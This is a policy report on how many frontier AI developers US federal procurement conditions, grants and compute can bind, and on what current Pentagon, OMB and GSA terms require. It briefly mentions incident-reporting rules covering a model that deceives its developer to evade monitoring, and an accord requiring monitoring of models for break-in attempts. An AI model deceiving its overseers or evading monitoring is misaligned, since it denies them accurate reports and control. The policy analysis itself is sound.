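# How many frontier AI developers federal procurement conditions can reach

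## What a procurement condition is and how its reach is measured

A procurement condition is an obligation that a company accepts to get a government contract, such as testing a model before release or reporting a security breach within three days. The United States government buys artificial intelligence from private companies, but it also pays for research on it and owns or funds some of the computers used to build it. It can attach the same kinds of obligations to grants and computing power.

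Federal agencies were setting procurement conditions before the current interest in AI. Schoemaker's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024) reports that federal contract awards exceed $760 billion a year and describes how agencies used that spending to make suppliers adopt cybersecurity controls. Such conditions have become more attractive for AI because the federal government has few other ways to influence AI developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events to June 2026, describes state laws on the most powerful models but no federal one. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Agencies can still change their own contracts. The General Services Administration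 (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, did so in October 2026 by issuing an AI clause ahead of formal rulemaking, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

A procurement condition binds only those who sign the contract. Not every frontier developer sells to government agencies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that procurement policies, however strong, can fully address the risks of frontier AI. The share of the industry these policies could cover depends on which developers count as part of the industry and what it takes to be covered.

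### Contracts, grants and public compute

Under a contract, the government is a customer buying something for its own use. Most contracts run under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook, which supplies standard clauses and dispute procedures. Agencies can also sign other transaction agreements, often for prototypes, which fall outside the FAR and whose terms the parties largely negotiate. A safety condition can therefore be a standard clause used in many contracts or a term negotiated for a single deal. Press reports on either kind of agreement tend to give the ceiling value, which is the most the agreement can pay if the agency uses every option. In the Defense Department's July 2025 awards to four AI developers, the ceiling was $200 million each. The amount an agency has committed may be far less than the ceiling.

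A grant supports work that the recipient carries out for some public purpose, and the agency acquires no product. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) treats grants as a separate lever that can reach state, local and private uses of AI. A grant condition normally applies only to the funded project.

Public compute means computing power, or sites for it, that the government owns, funds or allocates. California's CalCompute is a state example, though so far it is only a consortium with orders to draw up a plan. Conditions on public compute could in principle apply more directly to the dangerous part of a developer's work than conditions on a software purchase, because an applicant for a supercomputer usually wants it for training. They do not reach a company that has enough data centres of its own.

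Unlike a procurement condition, California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a sufficiently large model, whether or not they do business with the state government. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the penalty as up to $1 million per violation. A procurement condition binds only companies that sign a contract, and a contractor that breaks one risks losing its payment, the contract and its chance of winning the next one. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) accordingly classes procurement with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence, as a way of steering companies through money.

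Drafters who worry about the First Amendment like procurement conditions because they are easier to defend in court than regulation. A law that orders every developer to publish its risk assessments compels speech, and a developer can ask a court to strike it down. Some developers might also argue that publishing a model is itself expression. An agency that writes a test or a disclosure into its specification is describing what it wants to buy, and the company chooses whether to sign. Courts generally give the government more latitude as a buyer than as a regulator. However, under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make recipients give up constitutional rights outside the programme it funds.

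### What a safety condition might require

Pre-release testing is the obvious candidate for a procurement condition, since much of the system for it already exists. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to The American Bazaar, the June 2026 order adds a scheme under which developers can give the government access to models for up to 30 days before public release. Both arrangements are voluntary. A contract could require the same testing, but only from the company that signed it.

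A condition could also cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. A contract could go further by naming the standard that this protection must meet. Such a term would protect much less for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that others can run it without a contract with the developer.

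New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 both already require incident reports, but their deadlines differ widely. RAISE allows 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The events that must be reported also vary. SB 53 requires a report when, for instance, a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The GSA clause also has a 72-hour deadline, but MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes it as covering incidents that may affect government data and material violations of the clause itself. A model could therefore deceive its developer in a laboratory without the clause requiring a report.

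Legislators keep dropping the fourth candidate, outside audit. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE at some stage required outside evaluation, but the final texts require developers only to disclose whether they used it. Illinois has approved a bill that makes it compulsory. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' own safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, so they do not make up for the missing requirement. Procurement history suggests that outside audits matter. The Defense Department at first let its suppliers attest to their own cybersecurity, and when auditors visited nine federal contractors in 2019, they found many of the required controls missing, including some of the most basic. According to Schoemaker, the department then planned to require on-site validation before awarding contracts, but after meeting resistance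 over cost and paperwork, it cut the number of audits from about 221,000 to about 78,000.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Which companies qualify depends heavily on what "at or near" means, and lawmakers have tried several ways to define it.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. *SB 53 FAQs*, which explains a 2025 draft of the bill, identifies only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed this threshold. Brookings says that no current model meets it, but puts the law's coverage at five to eight companies. Its claim about models is hard to reconcile with Epoch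 AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, months before the bill became law. Epoch's estimate deserves more weight because it comes from a dataset of individual training runs. But developers do not always disclose their compute, so any list of companies that meet this test is partly guesswork.

The threshold is also fixed, so more models will cross it as training runs grow. Epoch's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. The number of developers will grow more slowly than these model counts, because one company may own a dozen models. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would give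 a steadier count. Including every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

The second test in SB 53 is revenue. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million. A revenue test exempts start-ups, but also a laboratory that is heavily funded by investors and sells almost nothing. Drafts in New York and Michigan used spending on training instead, which would cover that laboratory.

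Another way to count frontier developers is to rank them by capability and take those at the top. The June 2026 order does something similar. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities to determine which systems are "covered frontier models". Capability is arguably closer to what people worry about than the number of operations, but nobody outside the government can check a count based on classified benchmarks.

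Other measures produce different lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including Naver, G42 and Cohere, which few people would rank alongside OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute credits five companies with fuller frameworks, and five also have federal testing agreements, but only the first group includes Meta and only the second includes Microsoft. The number of frontier developers is therefore two, five or twelve depending on the measure, and a claim that conditions reach "most frontier developers" means little unless it states the threshold for counting as one.

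Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating firms instead of models. Models change almost weekly, and thresholds written with one training method in mind missed the first reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to a later stage of training. Regulating firms suits procurement well enough, since firms sign the contracts.

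### Three tests of reach

Reach is the share of frontier developers that a condition covers. A developer counts as covered only if it passes three tests.

A procurement condition reaches a developer directly only if the developer holds an agreement with the government. Some developers have never sold to the government, and some are foreign. Whether a condition reaches a company that supplies a model through another contractor depends on flow-down, the requirement that a prime contractor pass a clause on to its subcontractors or suppliers. Open-weight developers can fall outside a condition's reach even when agencies use their models, because an agency can download and run a model without signing anything with the company that trained it.

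The condition must also apply to the activity that creates the risk, which for a frontier developer may be training a model, using an unreleased model internally, or releasing it. Even a large agreement can cover none of these. The GSA clause covers products that handle government data and have a large language model as a material feature, and it generally excludes a contractor's purely internal back-office use. Its only limit on training is that contractors may not train on government data without authorization. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

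Reach as measured here excludes practices that companies voluntarily extend from their federal work to their commercial business, though such spillover is welcome. There is a serious argument that this test is too strict. Schoemaker observes that companies often extend processes they built for a federal buyer, and that the federal cybersecurity framework became a standard around the world in roughly this way. Something similar could happen with AI. But a company can withdraw a practice it extended voluntarily, and the GSA clause requires contractors to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, which makes a separate government deployment a natural way to comply.

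Finally, the developer must prefer compliance to leaving. No frontier developer would give up a contract over the paperwork in the defence cybersecurity programme, for which Schoemaker gives an annual cost of roughly $14,300 for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside one. But a developer might leave over a condition that could delay a flagship release or that overrides its own rules. An "any lawful use" term, for example, lets the government use a model for every lawful purpose, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Because this term removes restrictions, it also shows that not every condition makes a model safer. Leaving can cost a developer more than the contract itself. A developer that leaves on bad terms could be designated a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a company's products from its contracts and from its contractors' work on them, so the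 developer could lose private customers too.

### An invented example

Suppose there are ten frontier developers, A to J, with made-up capability weights that add up to 100: A has 30, B 20, C 15, D 10, E 8, F 6, G 5, H 3, I 2 and J 1. Four of them, including B and G, hold federal agreements. B's agreement covers only how an agency uses B's chatbot, so the safety condition does not apply to B's training or releases. G gives up its contract rather than accept the condition.

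| Stage | Developers left | Share by head count | Share by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | A to J | 100% | 100% |
| Hold an agreement | A, B, D, G | 40% | 65% |
| Condition binds the risky activity | A, D, G | 30% | 45% |
| Stay and comply | A, D | 20% | 40% |

By head count, the condition reaches 4/10 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/10 of developers. The weighted measure is the combined weight of the developers that pass all three tests divided by the total weight of all developers, here 40/100. Head count is the special case in which every developer has the same weight.

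If A leaves instead of G, two developers still comply and the head count is still 20%, but the weighted share drops to 15%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose A and D in the table comply, and the agency then signs up H, I and J on the same terms while A leaves in protest. Four developers now comply, so an official could accurately report as a success that reach by head count has doubled to 40%, even though reach by capability has fallen from 40% to 16%.

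The choice of weights is debatable. If the weights were raw scores on a benchmark where the leader has 60 points and the tenth developer has 40, the weighted share would always be close to the unweighted share. Weights based on training compute would differ much more between developers, because a few models used far more compute than most, a pattern that Epoch AI traces back to 2010.

By Ball's reasoning, the weighted figure is the better guide to present danger because new and world-changing capabilities are most likely to appear first at the frontier. The head count also matters, because he expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. At that rate, H, I and J could soon be training models as capable as A's current one.

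## Which frontier developers hold federal agreements

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four leading American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It has since added several more companies and excluded Anthropic. The GSA has offered a number of models to every federal agency at very low prices. Almost every large American developer now has a federal agreement of some kind, though some involve very little money and at least one covers a model that agencies could already download for free.

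### The 2025 defence awards

The awards came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which helps the armed forces adopt AI. OpenAI received the first in June 2025. The Defense Department's contract announcement, which the contract database HigherGov reproduces, names the contractor as OpenAI Public Sector LLC and describes a prototype other transaction agreement valued at $200 million. The company was to build prototypes for warfighting and "enterprise" use, meaning ordinary administration. OpenAI gave health care for service members and cyber defence as examples, and called the $200 million a ceiling.

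On 14 July 2025 CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's June award. The announcement listed the June award again, bringing the total to four awards with a combined ceiling of $800 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the office wanted to move beyond chatbots to "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal. All four awards are other transaction agreements with a two-year window, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, and Bowden (2025) also gives the term as two years. OpenAI's agreement seems to have started with a shorter term, since HigherGov shows an original end date of 15 June 2026, which the department later moved to 15 June 2027.

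The government obligated only $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, or 1% of the possible $200 million, and the total was still about $2 million on 31 March 2026. It is unclear how much the department obligated to Anthropic, Google and xAI at signing. If it obligated a similar amount to each, the initial total for the four agreements was about $8 million out of a possible $800 million, but this is only a guess.

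OpenAI has earned more from a less publicized deal. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations headquarters, gave it a one-year agreement for "AI platform training". A separate record on HigherGov lists the agreement at $3.5 million, all of it obligated. The department could also have paid OpenAI under other agreement numbers or classified agreements, so these two records may not cover all of the company's defence business. They still show that the press can describe a developer as a $200 million defence contractor when the government has committed far less money to it.

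Much of what the public knows about the other agreements comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Its reporters sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, covering all four companies. The documents include amendments that added deliverables to the 2025 awards after signing, though the government redacted the descriptions. The prototypes became the basis for the tools the department now runs on its classified networks.

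### Classified networks

Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress, that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first to deploy frontier models on classified government networks. In early 2026 the department wanted new terms for use on these networks. OpenAI accepted an amendment dated 27 February 2026, and Google and xAI soon reached their own follow-up agreements, as The Intercept reports. Anthropic refused to sign without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March the department designated it a supply-chain risk.

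On 1 May 2026 the department announced a larger group of companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection AI and Oracle. Oracle was added later the same day, which is why some reports, including Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026), count only seven. The list also includes xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The approvals cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

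The eight companies the department signed up include open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who gave Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as examples of infrastructure. Both also train their own models, so they can reasonably count as developers, but they may be on the list mainly because they host other companies' models. Oracle is a cloud provider and does not belong in a count of frontier developers.

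Nvidia and Reflection AI are harder to classify. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, but it also publishes open-weight models. Reflection AI, a start-up that Nvidia backs, raised $2 billion in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Michael described open source as a new effort for the department, and these two are the companies he is most likely to have meant. An agreement with an open-weight developer may matter more than its size suggests, because without one the developer would have no obligations to the agencies that run its model.

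It is also unclear how many of the eight had signed contracts. SiliconANGLE calls the agreements procurement contracts, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that only some of the companies were already on contract and that others were still finalising the details. The spokesperson's account is more specific, so it deserves more weight. The announcements also did not give the value of any agreement or make clear whether the government was paying. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* still described the department as having signed with eight companies, without separating finished contracts from unfinished ones. Any count that includes all eight therefore slightly overstates how many had signed contracts.

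The department also runs GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that it opened in December 2025. Google's Gemini was available there before its rivals. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had adopted the portal by May, according to a GeekWire figure that SiliconANGLE cites. OpenAI, Google and xAI are therefore the three developers whose models are available for both the department's classified and unclassified work.

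Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. As of September 2026, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A federal appeals court had upheld one of two designations against the company by the end of that month, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in mid-November. The Pentagon's most recent statement came in a CNBC interview with Michael, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported on 20 November. He said that the company was still a supply-chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but its account fits the court ruling. Michael's wording leaves room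 for other uses. In May, Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

### Discount deals for every agency

The GSA arranges its discounts through a programme called OneGov. The first OneGov deal for AI came in August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced that each agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Agencies order it through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products whose terms the GSA has already agreed with suppliers. Anthropic also made a $1 offer, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI reached OneGov deals in August and September 2025. It is unclear which of these later deals still applied in November 2026, and on what terms.

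Meta's deal is the least like a purchase because it covered Llama, a family of open-weight models that agencies could already download for free. Meta received no CDAO award in 2025 and was not among the eight companies cleared for classified networks, so it is the only large American developer whose known federal tie is based on a free product. Whether to count Meta depends on the purpose of the count. Meta clearly wants government users, but a customer who pays nothing and can get the model elsewhere has little leverage to enforce conditions.

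Anthropic still has a GSA deal despite its break with the Pentagon. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* sets out new terms that the company announced on 27 October 2026, seven months after the Pentagon's designation. Government organisations get 40% off usage-based prices for Claude, with no minimum spend. The offer covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local, tribal and territorial governments. They can buy directly from Anthropic or through resellers and, increasingly, the major clouds. The old $1 offer was due to expire on 31 October.

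In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but since the October deal the exclusion has applied mainly to the Pentagon. Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have increased roughly eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and the first doesn't separate federal customers from state and local ones. Still, the GSA would have had little reason to negotiate new prices if civilian agencies could not buy the product.

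A GSA deal is still less informative than a signed contract with an agency, because it only sets prices and terms for agencies that choose to order. With no minimum spend, the developer could sell nothing. At $1 per agency, even heavy use brought in almost no money, but under metered pricing a department now pays more when it uses the model more.

Voluntary pre-release testing agreements do not count here because the government buys nothing under them, so a developer that withdraws loses no sale. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 and that Anthropic and OpenAI renewed arrangements from 2024.

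### The developers side by side

The table covers companies that train models, so it leaves out Oracle. A dash means no such tie was known in November 2026. "None found" does not rule out an agreement, because classified contracts do not appear in public databases and a small purchase through a reseller may not carry the developer's name.

| Developer | 2025 CDAO award | Later Pentagon agreement | GSA deal | Sale only through a cloud or integrator | None found |
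|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025, now ends June 2027 | Cyber Command, Oct 2025; classified networks, Feb and May 2026 | Aug 2025 | – | – |
| Anthropic | July 2025; excluded since March 2026 | – | Oct 2026 | – | – |
| Google | July 2025 | Classified networks, May 2026 | 2025 | – | – |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | July 2025 | Classified networks, May 2026 | 2025 | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | Classified networks, May 2026 | 2025 | – | – |
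| Amazon | – | Classified networks, May 2026 | 2025 | – | – |
| Nvidia | – | Classified networks, May 2026 | – | – | – |
| Reflection AI | – | Classified networks, May 2026 | – | – | – |
| Meta | – | – | 2025, for Llama | – | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | Possible, none confirmed, Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – | Nov 2026 |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – | Nov 2026 |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | – | Nov 2026 |
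| Zhipu | – | – | – | – | Nov 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | – | – | – | Nov 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | – | – | – | – | Nov 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | – | – | – | – | Nov 2026 |

No developer clearly belongs in the column for sales only through a cloud or integrator. Mistral, the leading French developer, is the best candidate because American cloud companies resell its models, but no federal purchase is known. Anthropic would once have been listed there as well as under direct sales, because Claude reached classified networks as part of Maven, a toolkit that the defence contractor Palantir supplies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi are Chinese companies that publish the weights of many of their models. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are American start-ups with large private investments and no known federal sales.

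### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The government and the companies drew up the accord together, so its signatories can serve as a list of frontier developers.

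Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control in the one-page accord. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems. An independent external auditor then assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

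On paper, these duties go further than most of the procurement conditions described so far, because they apply during training and include the outside audit that legislators keep dropping from their bills. But the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and a company that ignored it would suffer little beyond embarrassment. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves. The text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time, but it sets no date.

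The signatories and the Pentagon's suppliers overlap only partly. Meta and Nvidia signed although neither had received a 2025 award, and Meta still has no known Pentagon agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, even though both companies had been on the Pentagon's classified-network list since May. Anthropic signed while the Pentagon was treating it as a security risk. A defence contract is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to get a developer to sign a voluntary promise.

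### Counting the developers

The counts below apply only the first test of reach, whether a developer holds an agreement. They treat the eight companies of May 2026 as holding Pentagon agreements, although some were still finalising theirs. For each denominator, the "before" figure includes Anthropic as a Pentagon supplier and the "after" figure excludes it.

Four of the accord's six signatories (67%) have Pentagon agreements: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia. If Anthropic still counted, the figure would be five of six (83%). Counting only the 2025 awards excludes Nvidia's agreement, which leaves four of six with Anthropic and three of six without it. Nvidia's inclusion is debatable, and removing it from the signatories as well gives four of five with Anthropic and three of five without it. If GSA deals also count, Anthropic's exclusion makes no difference, and the figure is five of six without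 Meta's free Llama arrangement or six of six with it.

The capability count starts from the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on 7 September, with 53 points each. If the frontier consists of those two developers, the Pentagon reached both before it excluded Anthropic and now reaches one. Later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took the lead alone with 58 points, so if only the leader counts as the frontier, the Pentagon now reaches no frontier developer.

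That definition is too narrow to be much use, because the lead changes every few weeks. A cut-off of 44 points includes more developers. That September, Xiaomi reported scores of 46.3 for its own best model, 45 for Zhipu and 44 for Moonshot. Google and xAI very probably score at least 44 too. That makes seven developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Xiaomi, Zhipu and Moonshot. Four of the seven (57%) had Pentagon agreements before the exclusion, and three (43%) have them now. Adding Meta would lower these shares to 50% and 37.5%. If GSA deals also count, the share of the seven stays at 57% whatever the Pentagon does about Anthropic.

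Reach is highest when developers are counted by training compute. OpenAI and xAI, the two developers that *SB 53 FAQs* placed above 10^26 operations, both have Pentagon agreements, so reach is 2/2, and excluding Anthropic changes nothing because it was not on the list. But that list dates from 2025, and Brookings' range of five to eight companies is probably more accurate. If the five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, reach is 4/5 before Anthropic is excluded and 3/5 after. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia to make eight gives 7/8 before and 6/8 after. Both lists of companies are guesses, but reach rises as more large American companies are counted.

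METR's list of twelve companies with published safety policies is a useful check because it includes foreign and smaller developers. The Pentagon has agreements with six of them (50%), namely OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. When Anthropic was included, the share was seven of twelve (58%). The other five are Meta, the American coding start-up Magic, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

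Excluding the lists of one or two companies, the Pentagon's current share ranges from 38% to 75%, mostly depending on whether the list includes Chinese developers. The wider capability list is the most informative because it is the only one that selects developers by what their models can do, regardless of where they are based or what they have promised. It is also the least favourable to procurement. Bringing Anthropic back would raise the Pentagon's count from three of the seven developers to four, and the remaining three, Xiaomi, Zhipu and Moonshot, are all Chinese.

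## What current contract terms require and whom they bind

A federal agreement does little for safety unless its terms cover how the developer trains, tests or releases its models. Most AI terms that agencies now use protect government data instead, and one Pentagon term removes limits that developers place on their own models. The few safety terms apply mainly to the product an agency buys.

### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term

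The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memo of 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the memo to give the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

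The "any lawful use" language changes what a contract permits, while the demand for unconstrained models may change the product itself. Developers enforce their usage policies partly by training models to refuse some requests and partly by screening requests and answers with programs called classifiers. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, reads Hegseth's wording as covering these technical controls too in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). If she is right, the department would prefer a model with fewer refusals, even where the developer added the refusals to prevent harm.

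The department defends the term by arguing that a private supplier should not decide which lawful military uses are off-limits. OpenAI accepted a version that, in the wording it published, lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes", subject to existing law and to safety and oversight protocols. But OpenAI also claims full discretion over its classifiers. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if a classifier blocked a lawful use, and the published excerpts do not settle the question. Anthropic refused the term, and the department then excluded the company.

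Hegseth's memo would also make it harder to add a safety condition to Pentagon contracts. It sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in statute, and it lists testing and certification among the possible blockers. The board could therefore waive a testing condition that rested only on department policy at its next meeting. Another primary buying criterion in the memo is that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. That leaves the department little time for its own testing, though it doesn't shorten the developer's testing before release.

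The memo is an order to officials, so a developer owes nothing under it until it signs a contract containing the term.

### The 2025 guidance on language models

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued guidance on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance carries out an executive order against what the President calls "woke AI". New contracts for language models must require the models to answer factual questions truthfully and not to favour "ideological dogmas". OMB also advises agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

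These rules are about accuracy and politics, so they don't protect data or make a developer much safer. They help safety mainly by requiring agencies to ask every seller for its acceptable use policy and for a model, system or data card, a summary that often includes known risks, mitigations and test scores. A developer could report the results of dangerous capability tests there. But the guidance doesn't say which tests a card must cover, and most leading developers publish such cards anyway. Hickok (2026) also criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

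An agency may ask for more, including how the vendor uses red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). But OMB wants such requests to stay relevant to the two principles, so an agency would struggle to use them to ask about biological weapons. OMB's list of possible extra requests also includes any change a vendor made to comply with a non-federal government's rules. Read literally, that includes California's, so a developer might have to tell a federal customer that it had altered a model to comply with SB 53.

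The guidance exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It doesn't require contract terms for models that agencies acquire under a free open-source licence, because there is no seller. When an agency buys through a reseller, OMB accepts that the information available will depend on whether the developer cooperates. Agencies have still had to act on the guidance, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) made it mandatory for its own purchases and those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

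### Security requirements in the 2026 defence act

Congress came closer to regulating developers' own security in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, poisoned training data and theft, and the department is supposed to build on existing schemes such as its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors.

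This has the clearest safety purpose of any current federal measure. A developer that protected its weights to a Pentagon standard would also protect the public if its commercial customers used the same model. If the Pentagon bought a separate version, the developer could apply the standard to that version alone.

Section 1513 binds companies only indirectly, once the department has written the framework into its acquisition rules and then into contracts. The act required a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026. A framework based on a statute should at least be safer from the Barrier Removal Board than one the department created on its own.

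### How the GSA clause changed

The GSA first circulated a draft of its clause, 552.239-7001, in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), but the version it published on 6 March drew the most criticism. The agency had planned to add that version to its next update of schedule contracts. After industry objected, it left the clause out of the update and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

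The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every kind of AI system. It gave the government ownership of its data and barred contractors from training on that data for other customers. It also extended the Pentagon's approach to civilian purchasing by giving the government an irrevocable licence, for the life of the contract, to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though the vendor did not have to retrain the model. Contractors could use only American AI systems, with no foreign components.

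Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, found that the draft's ban on refusals could conflict with its requirement for truthful answers. Vendors often block medical or legal questions because they do not trust the model to answer them reliably, and removing those blocks to satisfy the ban could result in untruthful answers. She still thought the GSA was right to want testing rights, data limits and a way to leave a supplier.

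In June the GSA narrowed the clause to large language models. It withdrew the lawful-purpose licence and replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the GSA also dropped the terms that overrode vendors' policies and guardrails. The June draft added definitions of four supply-chain roles, including "LLM Developer", and a separate flow-down clause for each. This could have mattered for safety, because a company would have had duties as the model's developer even if someone else held the federal contract.

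The GSA issued the final clause on 28 September and dropped those definitions and the four companion clauses. According to Mondaq (2026), the text still mentions the roles without defining them, and it is unclear whether the GSA will issue new companion clauses. The revisions removed the terms that conflicted most with developers' safeguards, but also the term that would have singled out developers.

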